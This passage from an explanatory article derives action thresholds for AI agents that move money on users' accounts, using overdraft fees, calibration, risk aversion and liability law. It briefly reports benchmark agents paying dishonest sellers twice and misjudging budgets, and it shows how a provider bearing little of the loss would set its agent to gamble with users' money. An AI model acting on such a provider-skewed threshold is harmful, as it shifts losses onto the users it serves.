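# Action thresholds for AI agents acting on user accounts under asymmetric error costs

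## Agents that act on a user's account

An AI agent with access to a user's account is a program, now usually a large language model connected to payment tools. It can report on the account and also make changes, such as moving money to savings, paying bills on a schedule, buying things and canceling subscriptions. The company that runs the agent, called the provider, decides what the agent may do without asking the user. Much of that decision is the choice of an action threshold, which is the lowest probability of a good outcome at which the agent acts without asking.

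Software was moving people's money automatically before language models could. The savings app Hello Digit used an algorithm to decide when to transfer money and how much, and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later fined the company over the overdrafts that followed. AI agents now increasingly buy data, computing and each other's services with little human involvement, according to *AgentBank* (2026), a design for a banking system whose customers are AI agents. The payment protocol x402 lets an agent pay for each request in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. Another protocol, AP2, passes the user's mandate (a record of what the user has authorised) on to the merchant. But the biggest US banks let outside agents view customers' accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*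 (2026).

### Instructions and forecasts

Some of this work is clerical. When a user writes "pay the $80 electricity bill on the 5th", the user has already made the decision, and the agent can go wrong only in carrying it out, by sending the wrong amount or paying the wrong company. Other instructions, such as "put whatever I don't need into savings", leave the decision to the agent. If it acts on the 1st of the month, it has to forecast what the account will need by the 30th. An action threshold sets how confident the agent must be in that forecast before it moves the money.

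Most account actions mix the two. A savings transfer depends almost entirely on a forecast of whether the user's income and spending will leave the money idle. With a scheduled payment, the user has set the payee and the date, but the agent may still have to judge whether the balance will cover the bill that day. A purchase depends on a guess that the user will want the item at that price and that the seller will deliver it. A cancellation depends on a guess that the user has finished with the service, and a wrong guess is harmless for a music subscription but serious for an insurance policy.

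Even a simple task can require an agent to make guesses that cost the user money if they are wrong. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) gave agents a wallet and had them buy data for financial questions, sometimes from dishonest sellers. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters, each time wrongly judging that they owed the money. The test exposed agents to sellers who try this, so the figure doesn't indicate how often it happens in ordinary shopping.

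### A $100 transfer

The running example is a checking account that holds $1,000. The agent proposes to move $100 of it into a savings account that pays 4% a year and leave it there for 30 days. If the user doesn't need that $100 in checking during that time, the user gains 100 × 0.04 × 30/365 dollars, or about $0.33. If the transfer causes the checking account to fall below zero, the bank charges $35. The numbers are illustrative, though the fee is close to what many American banks charge.

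Everything turns on whether the account can spare the $100 for 30 days. The agent has two choices and the world has two states, which gives four outcomes:

| | The account can spare $100 | The account cannot spare $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transfers | User gains $0.33 | User pays $35, less the $0.33 of interest |
| Agent holds back | User misses $0.33 | User loses nothing |

The top right cell is a wrong action, where the agent acts but should not have, and the bottom left is a missed action, where the agent holds back but should have acted. The error cost is what each mistake loses compared with the right choice in the same situation, so a missed transfer costs $0.33 and a wrong one costs about $35. If the user was going to spend $1,200 with no money coming in, the account would have gone below zero with or without the transfer, so the fee is not part of the transfer's error cost. The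 transfer causes the fee when the balance would otherwise have come within $100 of zero but stayed above it.

One fee wipes out the interest from about 106 successful transfers. At one transfer a month, that is almost nine years of good forecasts.

### Why "more likely than not" is the wrong rule

Here, a probability is how likely the good outcome is, given the balance, past spending and dates of known bills that the agent can see. An expected cost is the average of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability.

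Suppose the agent considers the same transfer for 100 users, each with a 90% chance that the account can spare the money, and the forecasts are accurate. If it acts for all of them, 90 users gain $0.33 each, or $29.70 in total, and ten users lose $35 each, or $350 in total. The expected cost per user is $3.50 for acting and about $0.30 in missed gains for holding back. Acting is therefore a bad mistake here, even though 90% of the accounts can spare the money.

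Acting and holding back have equal expected costs when the probability of a good outcome equals the cost of a wrong action divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of wrongly holding back. Above this threshold, acting is the better choice. The intuitive rule, to act whenever the good outcome is more likely than not, sets the threshold at 50%, which is right only when the two errors cost the same. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), which studies how well language models make such choices, uses this same decision between acting and holding back, with a separate cost for each error.

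A mistaken action doesn't always cost the user more than a mistaken delay. Suppose an agent must decide whether to pay a bill today from an account that may be short. If it pays and overdraws the account, the user owes the bank $35. If it waits and the account had enough money, the user owes the payee a late fee. If the late fee is also $35, 50% is a sensible confidence threshold for paying the bill, though it is far too low for the savings transfer. A single threshold for every action, such as 90%, will therefore make the agent too cautious with some actions and not cautious enough with others.

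All of this assumes that the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, about 99 in 100 of the events given a 99% probability should happen. Checking calibration takes many cases, because a single transfer can go wrong even if the 99% forecast was correct. When one error costs a hundred times as much as the other, small misstatements near the top of the scale do a lot of harm. If the agent reports 99% and the true frequency is 97%, three users in a hundred pay the fee instead of the expected one.

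An agent whose forecast falls below the threshold can escalate, handing the decision to the user instead of dropping the matter. But asking takes the user's time and attention, and someone who delegated an account so they could stop thinking about it will not want a question about every $0.33.

### What a mistake costs at the bank

The CFPB's *Overdraft Lending Very Large Financial Institutions* (2024) defines an overdraft as occurring when an account holds too little to cover a transaction and the bank pays it anyway. The bank typically charges a flat fee for each transaction it covers, then takes the advance and the fee out of the next deposit. In the running example, the transfer leaves $900 in the account, so it causes no overdraft. The fee comes two or three weeks later, when the rent goes out. US rules require a bank to get the customer's consent before it charges for covering a one-off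 card purchase or a cash withdrawal. They don't require this consent for checks, automated bank transfers or recurring card payments, so a user who never signed up for overdraft cover can still be charged a fee because of the agent's mistake.

The Congressional Research Service's *Overdraft* (2025) puts the usual flat overdraft fee at "around $35". The CFPB reported in December 2024 that 68% of banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets charged between $30 and $37, and that more than half charged exactly $35. Those figures appeared in a rule that would have limited large banks to $5 unless they could justify a higher fee by their costs or treated the overdraft as regulated credit. Congress overturned the rule before it took effect.

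Overdraft fees vary by bank. Gandel and Gillison (2026), in *US bank overdraft fees jump 9% to four-year high, data shows*, reported for Reuters that Bank of America charges $10 and Citi nothing, and that JPMorgan says 75% of the transactions that overdraw its customers' accounts carry no fee. Checkbook's *Overdraft Fees Remain Costly* cites a Bankrate survey of checking accounts that found an average fee of $26.77 in 2025. The risk of the same $100 transfer therefore depends on the bank. A $10 fee cancels the gains from about 30 successful transfers, compared with 106 for a typical fee, and at a bank with no fee the main danger is that a payment fails. Banks also change their terms. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) reports that BMO raised its fee from $15 to $20 this year and cut the negative balance it allows without a fee from $50 to $20.

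The error can also cost more than one fee. Most large institutions allow several fees a day, so three automatic payments that arrive at an empty account can cost $105 at $35 each. Some banks add another charge if the balance stays negative. A single $35 fee also understates the harm to people who are charged these fees frequently. The CFPB found that the 9% of consumers with more than ten overdraft or bounced-payment fees a year paid 79% of all such fees. It also found that banks where many customers overdraft tend to close more accounts against the customer's will.

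Forecasting the balance is harder than it looks because the displayed balance is not the amount available for every purpose. The CFPB notes that even people who watch their accounts closely may not know when a transaction will post or whether the bank will pay it. A card purchase can be authorized while the balance covers it, then settle days later, after other payments have drained the account. An agent that reads the balance once and subtracts $100 does not account for those payments.

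If the bank refuses the payment, the user avoids the overdraft fee but the bill goes unpaid. None of the 20 largest US banks still charges a fee for refusing a payment, according to NCLC. The payee may charge a late fee under its contract, and may take further action if the missed payment was for rent or insurance.

### Payments that come back and payments that do not

The cost of a wrong action also depends on whether anyone can undo it. A user can cancel a scheduled payment before it is sent. Banks in the United States process ordinary electronic transfers in batches that settle later the same day or on a following day, which leaves some time to stop or reverse an error. If the money is in the user's own savings account, an agent that notices the problem in time can move it back to checking and prevent an overdraft, but moving it back later doesn't reverse a fee the bank has already charged.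 The running example assumes the stricter case, in which the $100 stays in savings for the full 30 days.

Instant payments remove most of that room. The Federal Reserve uses the term for payments that reach the recipient immediately, at any hour, with the two banks settling at nearly the same moment. If the agent has paid the wrong person, the sender's bank can only ask for the money back. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), which govern the central bank's instant-payment service, the sender's bank files a return request, normally within 60 days. The receiving bank may agree to return all or part of the money, take up to ten business days to investigate, or refuse, which ends the process. Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account* tells customers that such payments are "final and irrevocable".

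Stablecoin payments over x402 work in much the same way. *Agent Money Benchmark* points out that an agent that corrects its answer after the payment settles does not get the money back. Finality matters most when the money goes to a stranger. An instant transfer between a user's own two accounts is just as final in law, but the user controls the receiving account and can send the money back.

Doing nothing also costs customers money, although the loss doesn't appear on their statements. Each missed action costs little, but the losses add up across millions of accounts. Customers of three US banks (JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Bank of America) keep about $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn them nothing, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. At the 4% rate in the running example, that money would earn $64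 billion a year. Some of it has to stay there to cover payments, and the forecasting problem is to work out how much.

### Who can end up paying

The $35 fee comes out of the user's account, so the user pays first. The provider pays only if it has promised to reimburse such losses or the law requires it to, but even when it doesn't pay, it may face an angry customer. The payee can lose when a payment fails or when it has to refund one, and can gain when an agent pays twice.

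A bank can profit when an agent overdraws a user's account. It may waive the fee, and it loses money when a customer abandons an account with a negative balance. But at several banks whose data the CFPB collected in 2023, those losses averaged $5 for each overdraft that carried a fee, while the average fee was $32.50. Banks also use automated systems to decide which overdrafts to pay, and the CFPB reports that some banks tune these systems to bring in fee revenue. A bank also can't easily tell whether the agent was at fault, because it may see what the agent spent but not what the user authorised. Bankers discussed this problem at an industry conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026).

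The provider sets the threshold, but much of the loss from a bad one can fall on someone else. A provider that counts only its own losses and a user who counts theirs could disagree about whether to move $100, even given the same account and forecast. It remains to be decided how sure the agent must be before it acts, and whose losses should determine that.

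## Setting the threshold from the costs of the two errors

Suppose for now that the user bears every loss. Let W be the cost of a wrong action and M the cost of a missed action, both measured relative to the right choice, which has zero cost.

| | The action would turn out well | The action would turn out badly |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 0 | W |
| Agent holds back | M | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the action would turn out well. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, since the user loses W only in the bad case, and holding back has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is at least as good when

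(1 − p) × W ≤ p × M

Adding p × W to both sides gives W ≤ p × (W + M). Dividing by W + M gives the action threshold:

p ≥ W / (W + M)

For the $100 transfer, W is about $35 and M is $0.33, so the threshold is 35 / 35.33, or about 99.1%. At a forecast of 98%, the expected cost is $0.70 for transferring and $0.32 for holding back, so the agent should hold back. At 99.5%, the expected costs are about $0.18 and $0.33, so it should transfer.

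The rule is much older than AI agents. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives the same expression for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease, and describes it as a standard result of Bayesian decision theory. *PRISM* (2026) derives a version for assistants that decide unprompted whether to offer help, and weights the cost of staying silent by the chance that the user needs the help. An account agent can likewise weight an uncertain cost by its probability. If a bank charges its $35 fee on only one overdraft in four, the expected fee is $8.75 and the threshold for the transfer drops to 96.4%.

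The formula needs both costs. Some test questions in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* leave one out, and the correct response is to name the missing cost and make no decision. Similarly, an agent that knows the overdraft fee but not what the user gains from saving can't apply the formula, however good its forecast.

### Four entries and one baseline

The right choice can also have costs and benefits. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule for programs that sort cases into two classes, with a separate cost for each combination of choice and outcome. The entries for an account agent are below, with the running example's values measured from the user's position before the decision, so a negative cost is a gain.

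| | The account can spare $100 | The account cannot spare $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transfers | c₁₁ = −$0.33 | c₁₀ = $34.67 |
| Agent holds back | c₀₁ = $0 | c₀₀ = $0 |

Threshold = (c₁₀ − c₀₀) / (c₁₀ − c₀₀ + c₀₁ − c₁₁)

This gives 34.67 / 35.00, again about 99.1%. The short formula is the general one with W written for c₁₀ − c₀₀ and M for c₀₁ − c₁₁.

Elkan's conditions for a reasonable cost matrix require each mistake to cost more than the right choice in the same situation. If one condition fails, the agent doesn't need a forecast. If the savings account paid less interest than checking, a transfer would lose money even when it caused no overdraft, so the agent should never make one. If the bank moved money back from savings for free whenever checking ran short, a transfer would do no harm, so the agent should always make it.

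Elkan also warned against measuring the entries of a cost matrix from different starting points. His example was a well-known set of German loan data, whose matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusing should be equal. The profit of 1 should be entered as a gain from lending to a customer who repays.

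The faulty matrix still gives the right threshold, which is to lend when the chance of repayment is at least 5/6, because adding the same amount to both entries in a column changes no decision (Ling and Sheng, 2008, *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*). But it gives the wrong totals. Elkan compared four customers who repay their loans with a group containing one customer from each of the matrix's four cells. The bank ends up 8 units better off with the first group, but the difference calculated from the matrix is 6.

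For an agent, the more dangerous mistake is to mix the two ways of counting. A designer might enter the $0.33 of interest as a gain when the agent transfers and again as a loss when it holds back. Counting the interest twice lowers the threshold to 98.1%, which doubles the failure rate the agent accepts. Elkan advised recording benefits instead of costs, all measured from the position before the decision. *One-Benefit Learning* (Zadrozny, 2005) explains that this is easier to do consistently because benefits are cash flows, while some costs are opportunities that someone has to imagine.

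Multiplying every entry by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold, so the designer can work in dollars or cents. The threshold depends only on the ratio of W to M, but it isn't equal to that ratio. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, treats the two as equal in its example with German loan data. It puts the threshold for classing a customer as a bad risk at 1/5, the ratio of the two costs, but Elkan's formula gives 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6. The mistake makes little difference when one error costs a hundred times as much as the other, but when the errors cost the same, it gives a threshold of 100% instead of 50%.

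### High stakes and high thresholds

An agent needs to be more confident to make a smaller transfer. Moving $10 instead of $100 earns only about $0.03 in 30 days, while the overdraft fee is still $35, so the threshold rises to about 99.9%. One fee cancels the interest from more than a thousand successful $10 transfers. A $10 transfer is less likely to overdraw the account, though, which matters when the agent chooses the amount.

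A user who is trying to build a saving habit might value each successful transfer at more than the interest alone, say $2 in total. M is then $2, and the threshold falls to 35/37, or about 94.6%. The account records contain the interest rate and the fee but not this preference, so the agent has to learn it from the user.

With bills, failing to act can be the more costly error. Suppose an electricity bill is due today and the agent can't tell whether the user has already paid it some other way. Paying it twice would cost the user about $5 of trouble to get the money back, and failing to pay it would bring a $30 late fee. The agent should therefore pay if the probability that the bill is still unpaid is above a threshold of 5/35, or about 14%. Even if there is an 80% chance that the user has already paid, the agent should pay, because the expected cost of paying is $4, compared with $6 for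 not paying.

The threshold would still be 14% for a much larger bill if a double payment cost $500 to sort out and a missed one cost $3,000. A high threshold is right when a wrong action costs far more than a missed one, which isn't always the case when the sums are large. If an insurance policy is about to lapse, waiting to be sure can be riskier than paying.

### Costs that differ from case to case

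Even within one kind of action, the costs can differ from case to case. Zadrozny and Elkan's *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* uses the example of a charity that spends $0.68 on each request for a donation. The charity should write to a person only if the chance of a donation, multiplied by the amount that person would probably give, is more than $0.68. The chance must therefore be more than 3.4% for someone likely to give $20, and more than 34% for someone likely to give $2. The charity should not write to someone likely to give $0.50, even if the donation is certain.

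For card payments, the threshold can rise with the amount. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the whole sum, and one that approves a genuine payment earns 2%. Refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. With these figures, the bank should approve a $10 payment if it is at least 60% sure the payment is genuine, but a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96% sure. For the savings transfer, the threshold falls as the amount rises, because the loss is a fixed fee and the gain grows with the sum. A designer therefore can't assume that larger amounts always need more confidence or always need less.

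Suppose a provider nevertheless sets a single threshold of 95% for every action. The agent will make a $100 savings transfer at 96%, even though acting has an expected cost of $1.40 and holding back has one of $0.32. It will also not pay the electricity bill when there is a 60% chance that the bill is unpaid, even though not paying has an expected cost of $18 and paying has one of $2. Raising the threshold would prevent more transfers like this one but make the agent miss more bills, and lowering it would have the opposite effect.

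The benefit of separate thresholds depends on how far apart they are and how many forecasts fall between them. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics* is a tutorial that tests Elkan's formula on about 142,000 card payments. The thresholds range from roughly 67% confidence that a payment is genuine, for the smallest amounts, to 98% for the largest. After the model was recalibrated, using a separate threshold for each payment earned €238,588, and using the average threshold for every payment earned €238,328. The test data contained only 246 frauds, so the €260 difference could easily be chance. The model also gave most payments a fraud probability close to zero, so the choice of threshold affected few of them. Thresholds for account actions range much more widely, from 14% for the bill to 99.9% for the small transfer, so a single threshold would cost more there.

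In *Instance-dependent cost-sensitive learning*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues trained six types of model on nine data sets from fraud detection, marketing, customer retention and credit. They trained each type twice, once with average costs and once with the costs of each individual case. Training with individual costs reduced the average expected cost for five of the six types and made no difference to the other. Most of the models did slightly worse on ordinary measures of accuracy, which ignore how much each mistake costs. A provider that judges its agent by the share of correct decisions could therefore reject the version that costs users less.

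The costs of individual cases are also estimates. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) points out that the cases with known costs are not typical of all cases. An account agent would have this problem with overdrafts. It can see what overdrafts cost the users who had them, but those users may have different account terms from users who have never been overdrawn.

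### Misjudging the ratio

The table gives the threshold an agent would use if it underestimated or overestimated W/M, the ratio of the two costs.

| Estimated ratio | $100 transfer | Errors cost the same | Bill that may already be paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the true ratio | 91.4% | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| Half the true ratio | 98.2% | 33.3% | 7.7% |
| Correct | 99.1% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Twice the true ratio | 99.5% | 66.7% | 25.0% |
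| Ten times the true ratio | 99.9% | 90.9% | 62.5% |

If the estimated cost ratio is off by a factor of two, the savings threshold hardly changes in percentage points, but the failure rate the agent accepts roughly doubles or halves. If the estimate is ten times too low, the agent accepts nine times as many failures as it should.

An error in the estimated cost ratio leads to a wrong decision only when the forecast falls between the mistaken threshold and the right one, but errors in one direction do more harm. If the agent puts the ratio for the savings transfer ten times too low, it will transfer at 91.4% confidence, which can lose the user up to about $2.70 per decision on average. If it puts the ratio ten times too high, the user loses at most $0.30 in missed interest. With the bill, overestimating the ratio does more damage, since an agent that waits for 62.5% confidence can lose the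 user nearly $17 per decision. When the costs are uncertain, it is sensible to lean towards the cheaper mistake, which means holding back on the transfer and paying the bill.

Small errors in the cost ratio may be tolerable. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) studied software that watches a data stream and decides when a language model is worth calling. Random variation of about 30% in the price of a call raised total costs by less than 5%, and much larger variation raised them by 15–20%. Random errors partly cancel out, but a provider that builds a misjudged ratio into the agent repeats the same error for every user. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that, for the related choice between acting and asking a person, only one threshold minimises the expected cost when the probabilities are calibrated.

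### Losses the user cannot absorb

The obvious objection to this rule is that it is based on average outcomes, while each user bears their own losses. Suppose an agent can save the user $60 by paying a year's insurance in advance, but the user will miss the rent and lose $3,000 if the agent has misjudged the account. The agent should then pay only if the probability that it has judged the account correctly is above 98%. At 99%, paying in advance gains the user $29.40 on average, so under the rule the agent should pay. Yet one user in a hundred would lose $3,000, and if that user can't find the money, the other 99 users' savings are no help. A user who faced a hundred independent decisions like this would have a 63% chance of at least one such loss.

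Setting the threshold partly involves counting some dollars more than others, because a risk-averse person will accept a lower average return to avoid a large loss. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to be risk-averse about the agents' own resources, in the hope that people could then afford to pay a misaligned agent to cooperate. Its definition of risk aversion works equally well for a user's money. It gives a gain or loss of x dollars a utility of −e^(−0.01x), so each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before. The paper describes the intended disposition as "risk-averse, not timid". Someone with this utility would value a coin flip for $100 or nothing at about $38, and so would rather have a certain $40, but would still turn down a certain $5 for a 75% chance of $600.

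The threshold formula still holds, with W and M now measured in utility. For the savings transfer, the threshold rises only from 99.1% to 99.2%, because $35 is a small loss on this scale. The change is much greater for large sums. If a wrong action costs $500 and a missed one costs $50, the threshold in dollars is 90.9%, the same as for costs of $50 and $5. With the risk-averse utility, it is 93.0% for the smaller pair and 99.7% for the larger. High stakes therefore require more confidence in the sense that scaling up both costs by the same factor raises the threshold.

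Dhoot and colleagues chose this utility function partly because the resulting choices don't depend on how much the agent already has, which makes training easier. That is a drawback for household accounts, because a $35 fee does more harm to someone with $40 left than to someone with $4,000. *Consumer Autonomy or Illusion?* (2025) uses a different function, in which an extra dollar becomes more valuable as spending approaches zero. It argues that a consumer who maximises this utility need never run out of money, because any plan that ends in ruin can be improved by keeping a little back for the next period. Maximising average utility can therefore still take ruin into account, if the utility function is suitable. However, the result assumes that the consumer can cut spending as far as necessary, which few people can do with rent.

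A designer could instead keep the formula and assign ruin a very high cost. If ruin costs $100,000 and the transfer earns $0.33, the threshold is 99.9997%. But nobody can tell whether an agent's 99.9997% confidence should really be 99.99%, which would be far too low to act on.

A hard limit avoids that problem by ruling out some actions whatever the forecast. Suppose the user can't afford to lose more than $60 this month, and three automatic payments are due on the same day. If the transfer goes wrong, the fees could reach $105. The threshold for a $105 loss is 99.7%, so the formula would allow the transfer at a 99.9% chance of success, but the limit forbids it. The ordinary threshold still applies to actions that can't lose more than $60. The limit also blocks some actions that would benefit the user on average, and the designer has to decide which losses to count, because almost any payment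 could lead to disaster through some unlikely chain of events.

A designer can instead limit the probability of disaster. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026), a paper on agents that create other agents, describes a method for maximizing useful work relative to cost while keeping the chance of any catastrophe during the whole task below a set level. The method gives each risky action a share of the allowed risk and approves no more once that allowance runs out. If a user accepts a 1% chance of ruin in a year and the agent expects to take 100 risky actions, an equal share is 0.01% each, so the agent needs at least 99.99% confidence that each action will not cause ruin. The total risk stays within 1% even if the failures are linked, as long as the individual probabilities are right.

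*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) found in simulations that limits on individual actions do not bound the total loss, so the system needs to keep a running total. Leaving that to the language model is risky. *BAGEN* (2026) tested five leading models on estimating whether they would stay within a budget, and found that they were too optimistic and slow to recognise failure. The payment software should therefore keep the total and refuse any action that would push it over the limit.

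## Deciding whose costs count

When a $100 transfer goes wrong, the user may lose $35 while the provider loses only the time it takes to answer a complaint. The formula gives very different thresholds for these two losses. If the provider sets the threshold using its own loss, its agent will take risks with the user's money that the user would refuse.

### The provider's threshold

Let s be the provider's cost share, the fraction of W that it ends up paying through refunds, complaints and lost customers. Let b be its own gain from an action that turns out well. A wrong action then costs the provider s × W and a missed one costs it b. Putting these in place of W and M in the threshold formula gives the provider's threshold:

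p ≥ s × W / (s × W + b)

Suppose the provider gains $0.33 from a successful transfer, as the user does, but pays only 10% of the loss from a failed one. Its threshold is 3.50 / 3.83, or about 91.4%, while the user's is 99.1%. The thresholds differ only because the provider bears less of the loss. The provider accepts up to an 8.6% chance of failure, over nine times what suits the user. At a forecast of 95%, the provider expects to lose about $0.18 by transferring and $0.31 by holding back, so its agent makes the transfer. That transfer costs the user an expected $1.75.

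The table keeps the provider's gain at $0.33 and varies only its share of the loss.

| Provider's share of the loss | Provider's threshold | Failures it accepts per 1,000 transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.1% | 9 |
| 50% | 98.1% | 19 |
| 10% | 91.4% | 86 |
| 1% | 51.5% | 485 |
| 0% | 0% | 1,000 |

The provider's gain will rarely equal the user's. A provider that pays 10% of the losses and receives 10% of the gains (about $0.03 per transfer) has the same threshold as the user, because the 10% cancels out. A provider that charges a flat monthly subscription may gain almost nothing from one more successful transfer. If b is $0.01, its threshold is 99.7%, and its agent is more cautious than the user would like.

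Commissions, by contrast, lower the provider's threshold for buying. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats such payments as a conflict of interest and mentions Daydream, an AI shopping service that takes a 20% commission on sales, or $10 on a $50 shirt. Suppose the user gets $6 of value beyond the price from a shirt they want, and loses $12 in postage and trouble on one they have to send back. The user's threshold is 12/18, or about 67%. If the provider pays a tenth of the user's loss and earns no commission on returned shirts, its threshold is 1.20/11.20, or about 11%.

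If the provider keeps part of the interest, its threshold falls and the user's rises. Suppose the savings earn 4% but the provider passes on only 1%. On $100 over 30 days, the provider keeps about $0.25 and the user gets $0.08. The provider keeps its $0.25 even if the transfer causes an overdraft, so it profits from acting whenever (1 − p) × $3.50 is less than $0.25, or at any forecast above about 93%. The user now has less to gain, so the user's threshold rises to 99.8%. The provider accepts about 30 times the failure rate that suits the user. If it charged a flat $4 per transfer instead, it would profit from every transfer whatever the forecast, because an overdraft costs it only $3.50.

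### What full reimbursement has to cover

A provider that refunds everything the user loses, every time, has a cost share of 100%, and with a gain of $0.33 its threshold is the same as the user's. Suppose instead that an overdraft costs the user a $35 fee, a $25 late charge on another bill, and an hour of phone calls and worry that the user would pay $20 to avoid. The provider promises full reimbursement but covers only the $35 fee, and only half of the users claim it. On average it pays $17.50 of an $80 loss, a cost share of 22%. Its threshold is then 98.1% and the user's is 99.6%, so its agent accepts more than four times as many failures as it should.

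Users often have good reason not to claim compensation. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident law, Shavell (2005) explains that victims sue only when the harm is greater than the cost of suing. In his example, an injurer could spend 1 to reduce the chance of a harm of 100 from certainty to 1%, but suing would cost the victim 200. Nobody sues, so the injurer spends nothing and the harm always happens. If victims did sue, the injurer would take the precaution and the expected total cost, including lawsuits, would be 4. Similarly, a user may find that recovering a $35 fee takes more effort than it is worth. A provider can fix this by refunding fees as soon as they appear on the account, before users claim them. A promise to refund is not enough on its own. Hello Digit guaranteed to cover the overdrafts it caused but often refused to pay.

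The provider may also dispute that its transfer caused the overdraft. Shavell describes the usual legal test, under which a defendant pays in full if it was more than 50% likely to be the cause and pays nothing otherwise. Suppose that each of 100 overdrafts had a 40% chance of being caused by the transfer, and that otherwise the account would have gone below zero anyway. The transfers caused about 40 of the overdrafts, but under this test the provider pays for none. If it instead paid 40% of each $35 fee, or $14, its total payment would about equal the harm it caused.

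A guarantee that covers only wrong actions can make an agent too cautious. In the example of the electricity bill that the user may already have paid, a double payment costs $5 and a missed one costs $30. If the provider refunds double payments in full but bears only a tenth of the late fees, its threshold for paying the bill is 5/8, or 62.5%, compared with the user's 14%. Its agent will leave the bill unpaid even when there is a 50% chance that the user still owes it. Refunds make the two thresholds equal only if they cover the same share of both costs.

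Competition between providers could in principle make them as careful as liability would. Shavell shows that when customers can see how risky each firm's product is, firms take the right amount of care without any liability, because customers pay less for a risky product. When customers know only the average risk, a firm can't charge more for a safer product, so it doesn't spend money on safety. Action thresholds look much more like the second case, since an agent that causes an overdraft on 2% of its monthly transfers will run for about four years, on average, before the user sees the first one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's earlier work to AI agents and concludes that any party not exposed to a loss will probably spend too little on preventing it.

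### Careless users and careless providers

Full reimbursement weakens the user's incentive to help prevent errors. Suppose the user knows about a $900 car repair that the agent can't see. Telling the agent takes a minute, which the user values at $0.50, and cuts the chance of an overdraft from 10% to 1%, saving $3.15 on average. A user who bears the loss will tell the agent, but one who gets every dollar back has no financial reason to. In Shavell's model, which gives the extreme version of this result, fully compensated victims take no care at all.

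The standard remedy, called contributory negligence, is to withhold compensation from victims who were careless themselves. In Shavell's model, this rule leads both sides to take the right amount of care if courts set the standard correctly. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI agents, under which the provider would be responsible for unsafe automation it controls and the account holder for knowingly overriding required warnings. A savings agent could ask once a month about large upcoming payments, and the provider could refuse a refund to a user who gave a false answer. A vague duty to watch one's account would be much worse, because it would let the provider blame the user for almost any overdraft.

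The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested looking for the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. Shavell notes that this approach works when either party could prevent the accident alone. The provider can easily check the balance and the dates of known bills, while only the user knows about the car repair, so each is the least-cost avoider of a different kind of overdraft. *Private Disordering*, an article on card fraud, defends the federal caps on what consumers lose to unauthorized payments. Users should have similar protection from overdrafts they had no way to foresee.

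American courts have a test for negligence that fits action thresholds well. Under the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand, someone is negligent if the probability of a loss multiplied by its size is greater than the burden of preventing it, as *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) explains. Holding back is a precaution. Its burden is the user's expected loss of interest, p × $0.33, and it prevents an expected loss of (1 − p) × $35. Transferring is therefore negligent at any forecast below 99.1%, where the loss prevented is greater than the burden. The user's threshold thus becomes a standard of care, and an agent that transfers at 95% falls short of it even though 95 in 100 such transfers do no harm.

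Under the formula, the best level of care minimizes the combined cost of precautions and expected accidents, so the most care isn't always best. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of an accident that would cause a loss of 100 and has a 15% chance of happening without precautions. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces the chance to 10%, while high care costs 6 and reduces it to 8%. The cost of care plus the expected loss is 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care. Moderate care is best because moving to high care costs another 3 but prevents only 2 of expected loss. Similarly, an extra balance check before each transfer is worth having if it prevents more expected loss than it costs.

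Making the provider pay only when it was negligent has two disadvantages compared with strict liability, which makes it pay for every loss it causes. To decide whether the provider was negligent, a court would have to establish what the agent forecast and what threshold it applied, whereas under strict liability it would only have to establish that the transfer caused the loss. And a provider that met the standard of care would pay nothing for the losses its agent still caused, so it would have no reason to consider whether making so many transfers was worthwhile. Shavell finds that the negligence rule leads to too much of a risky activity for this reason. The standard is also open to dispute. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents built for one field should meet a higher standard than general-purpose ones, but warns that this could discourage companies from building specialized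 agents.

### Facts, values and forecasts

Liability can make a provider count a loss, but someone has to decide which losses count and how much, and account data cannot settle that. Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about a similar problem called "inductive risk", the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

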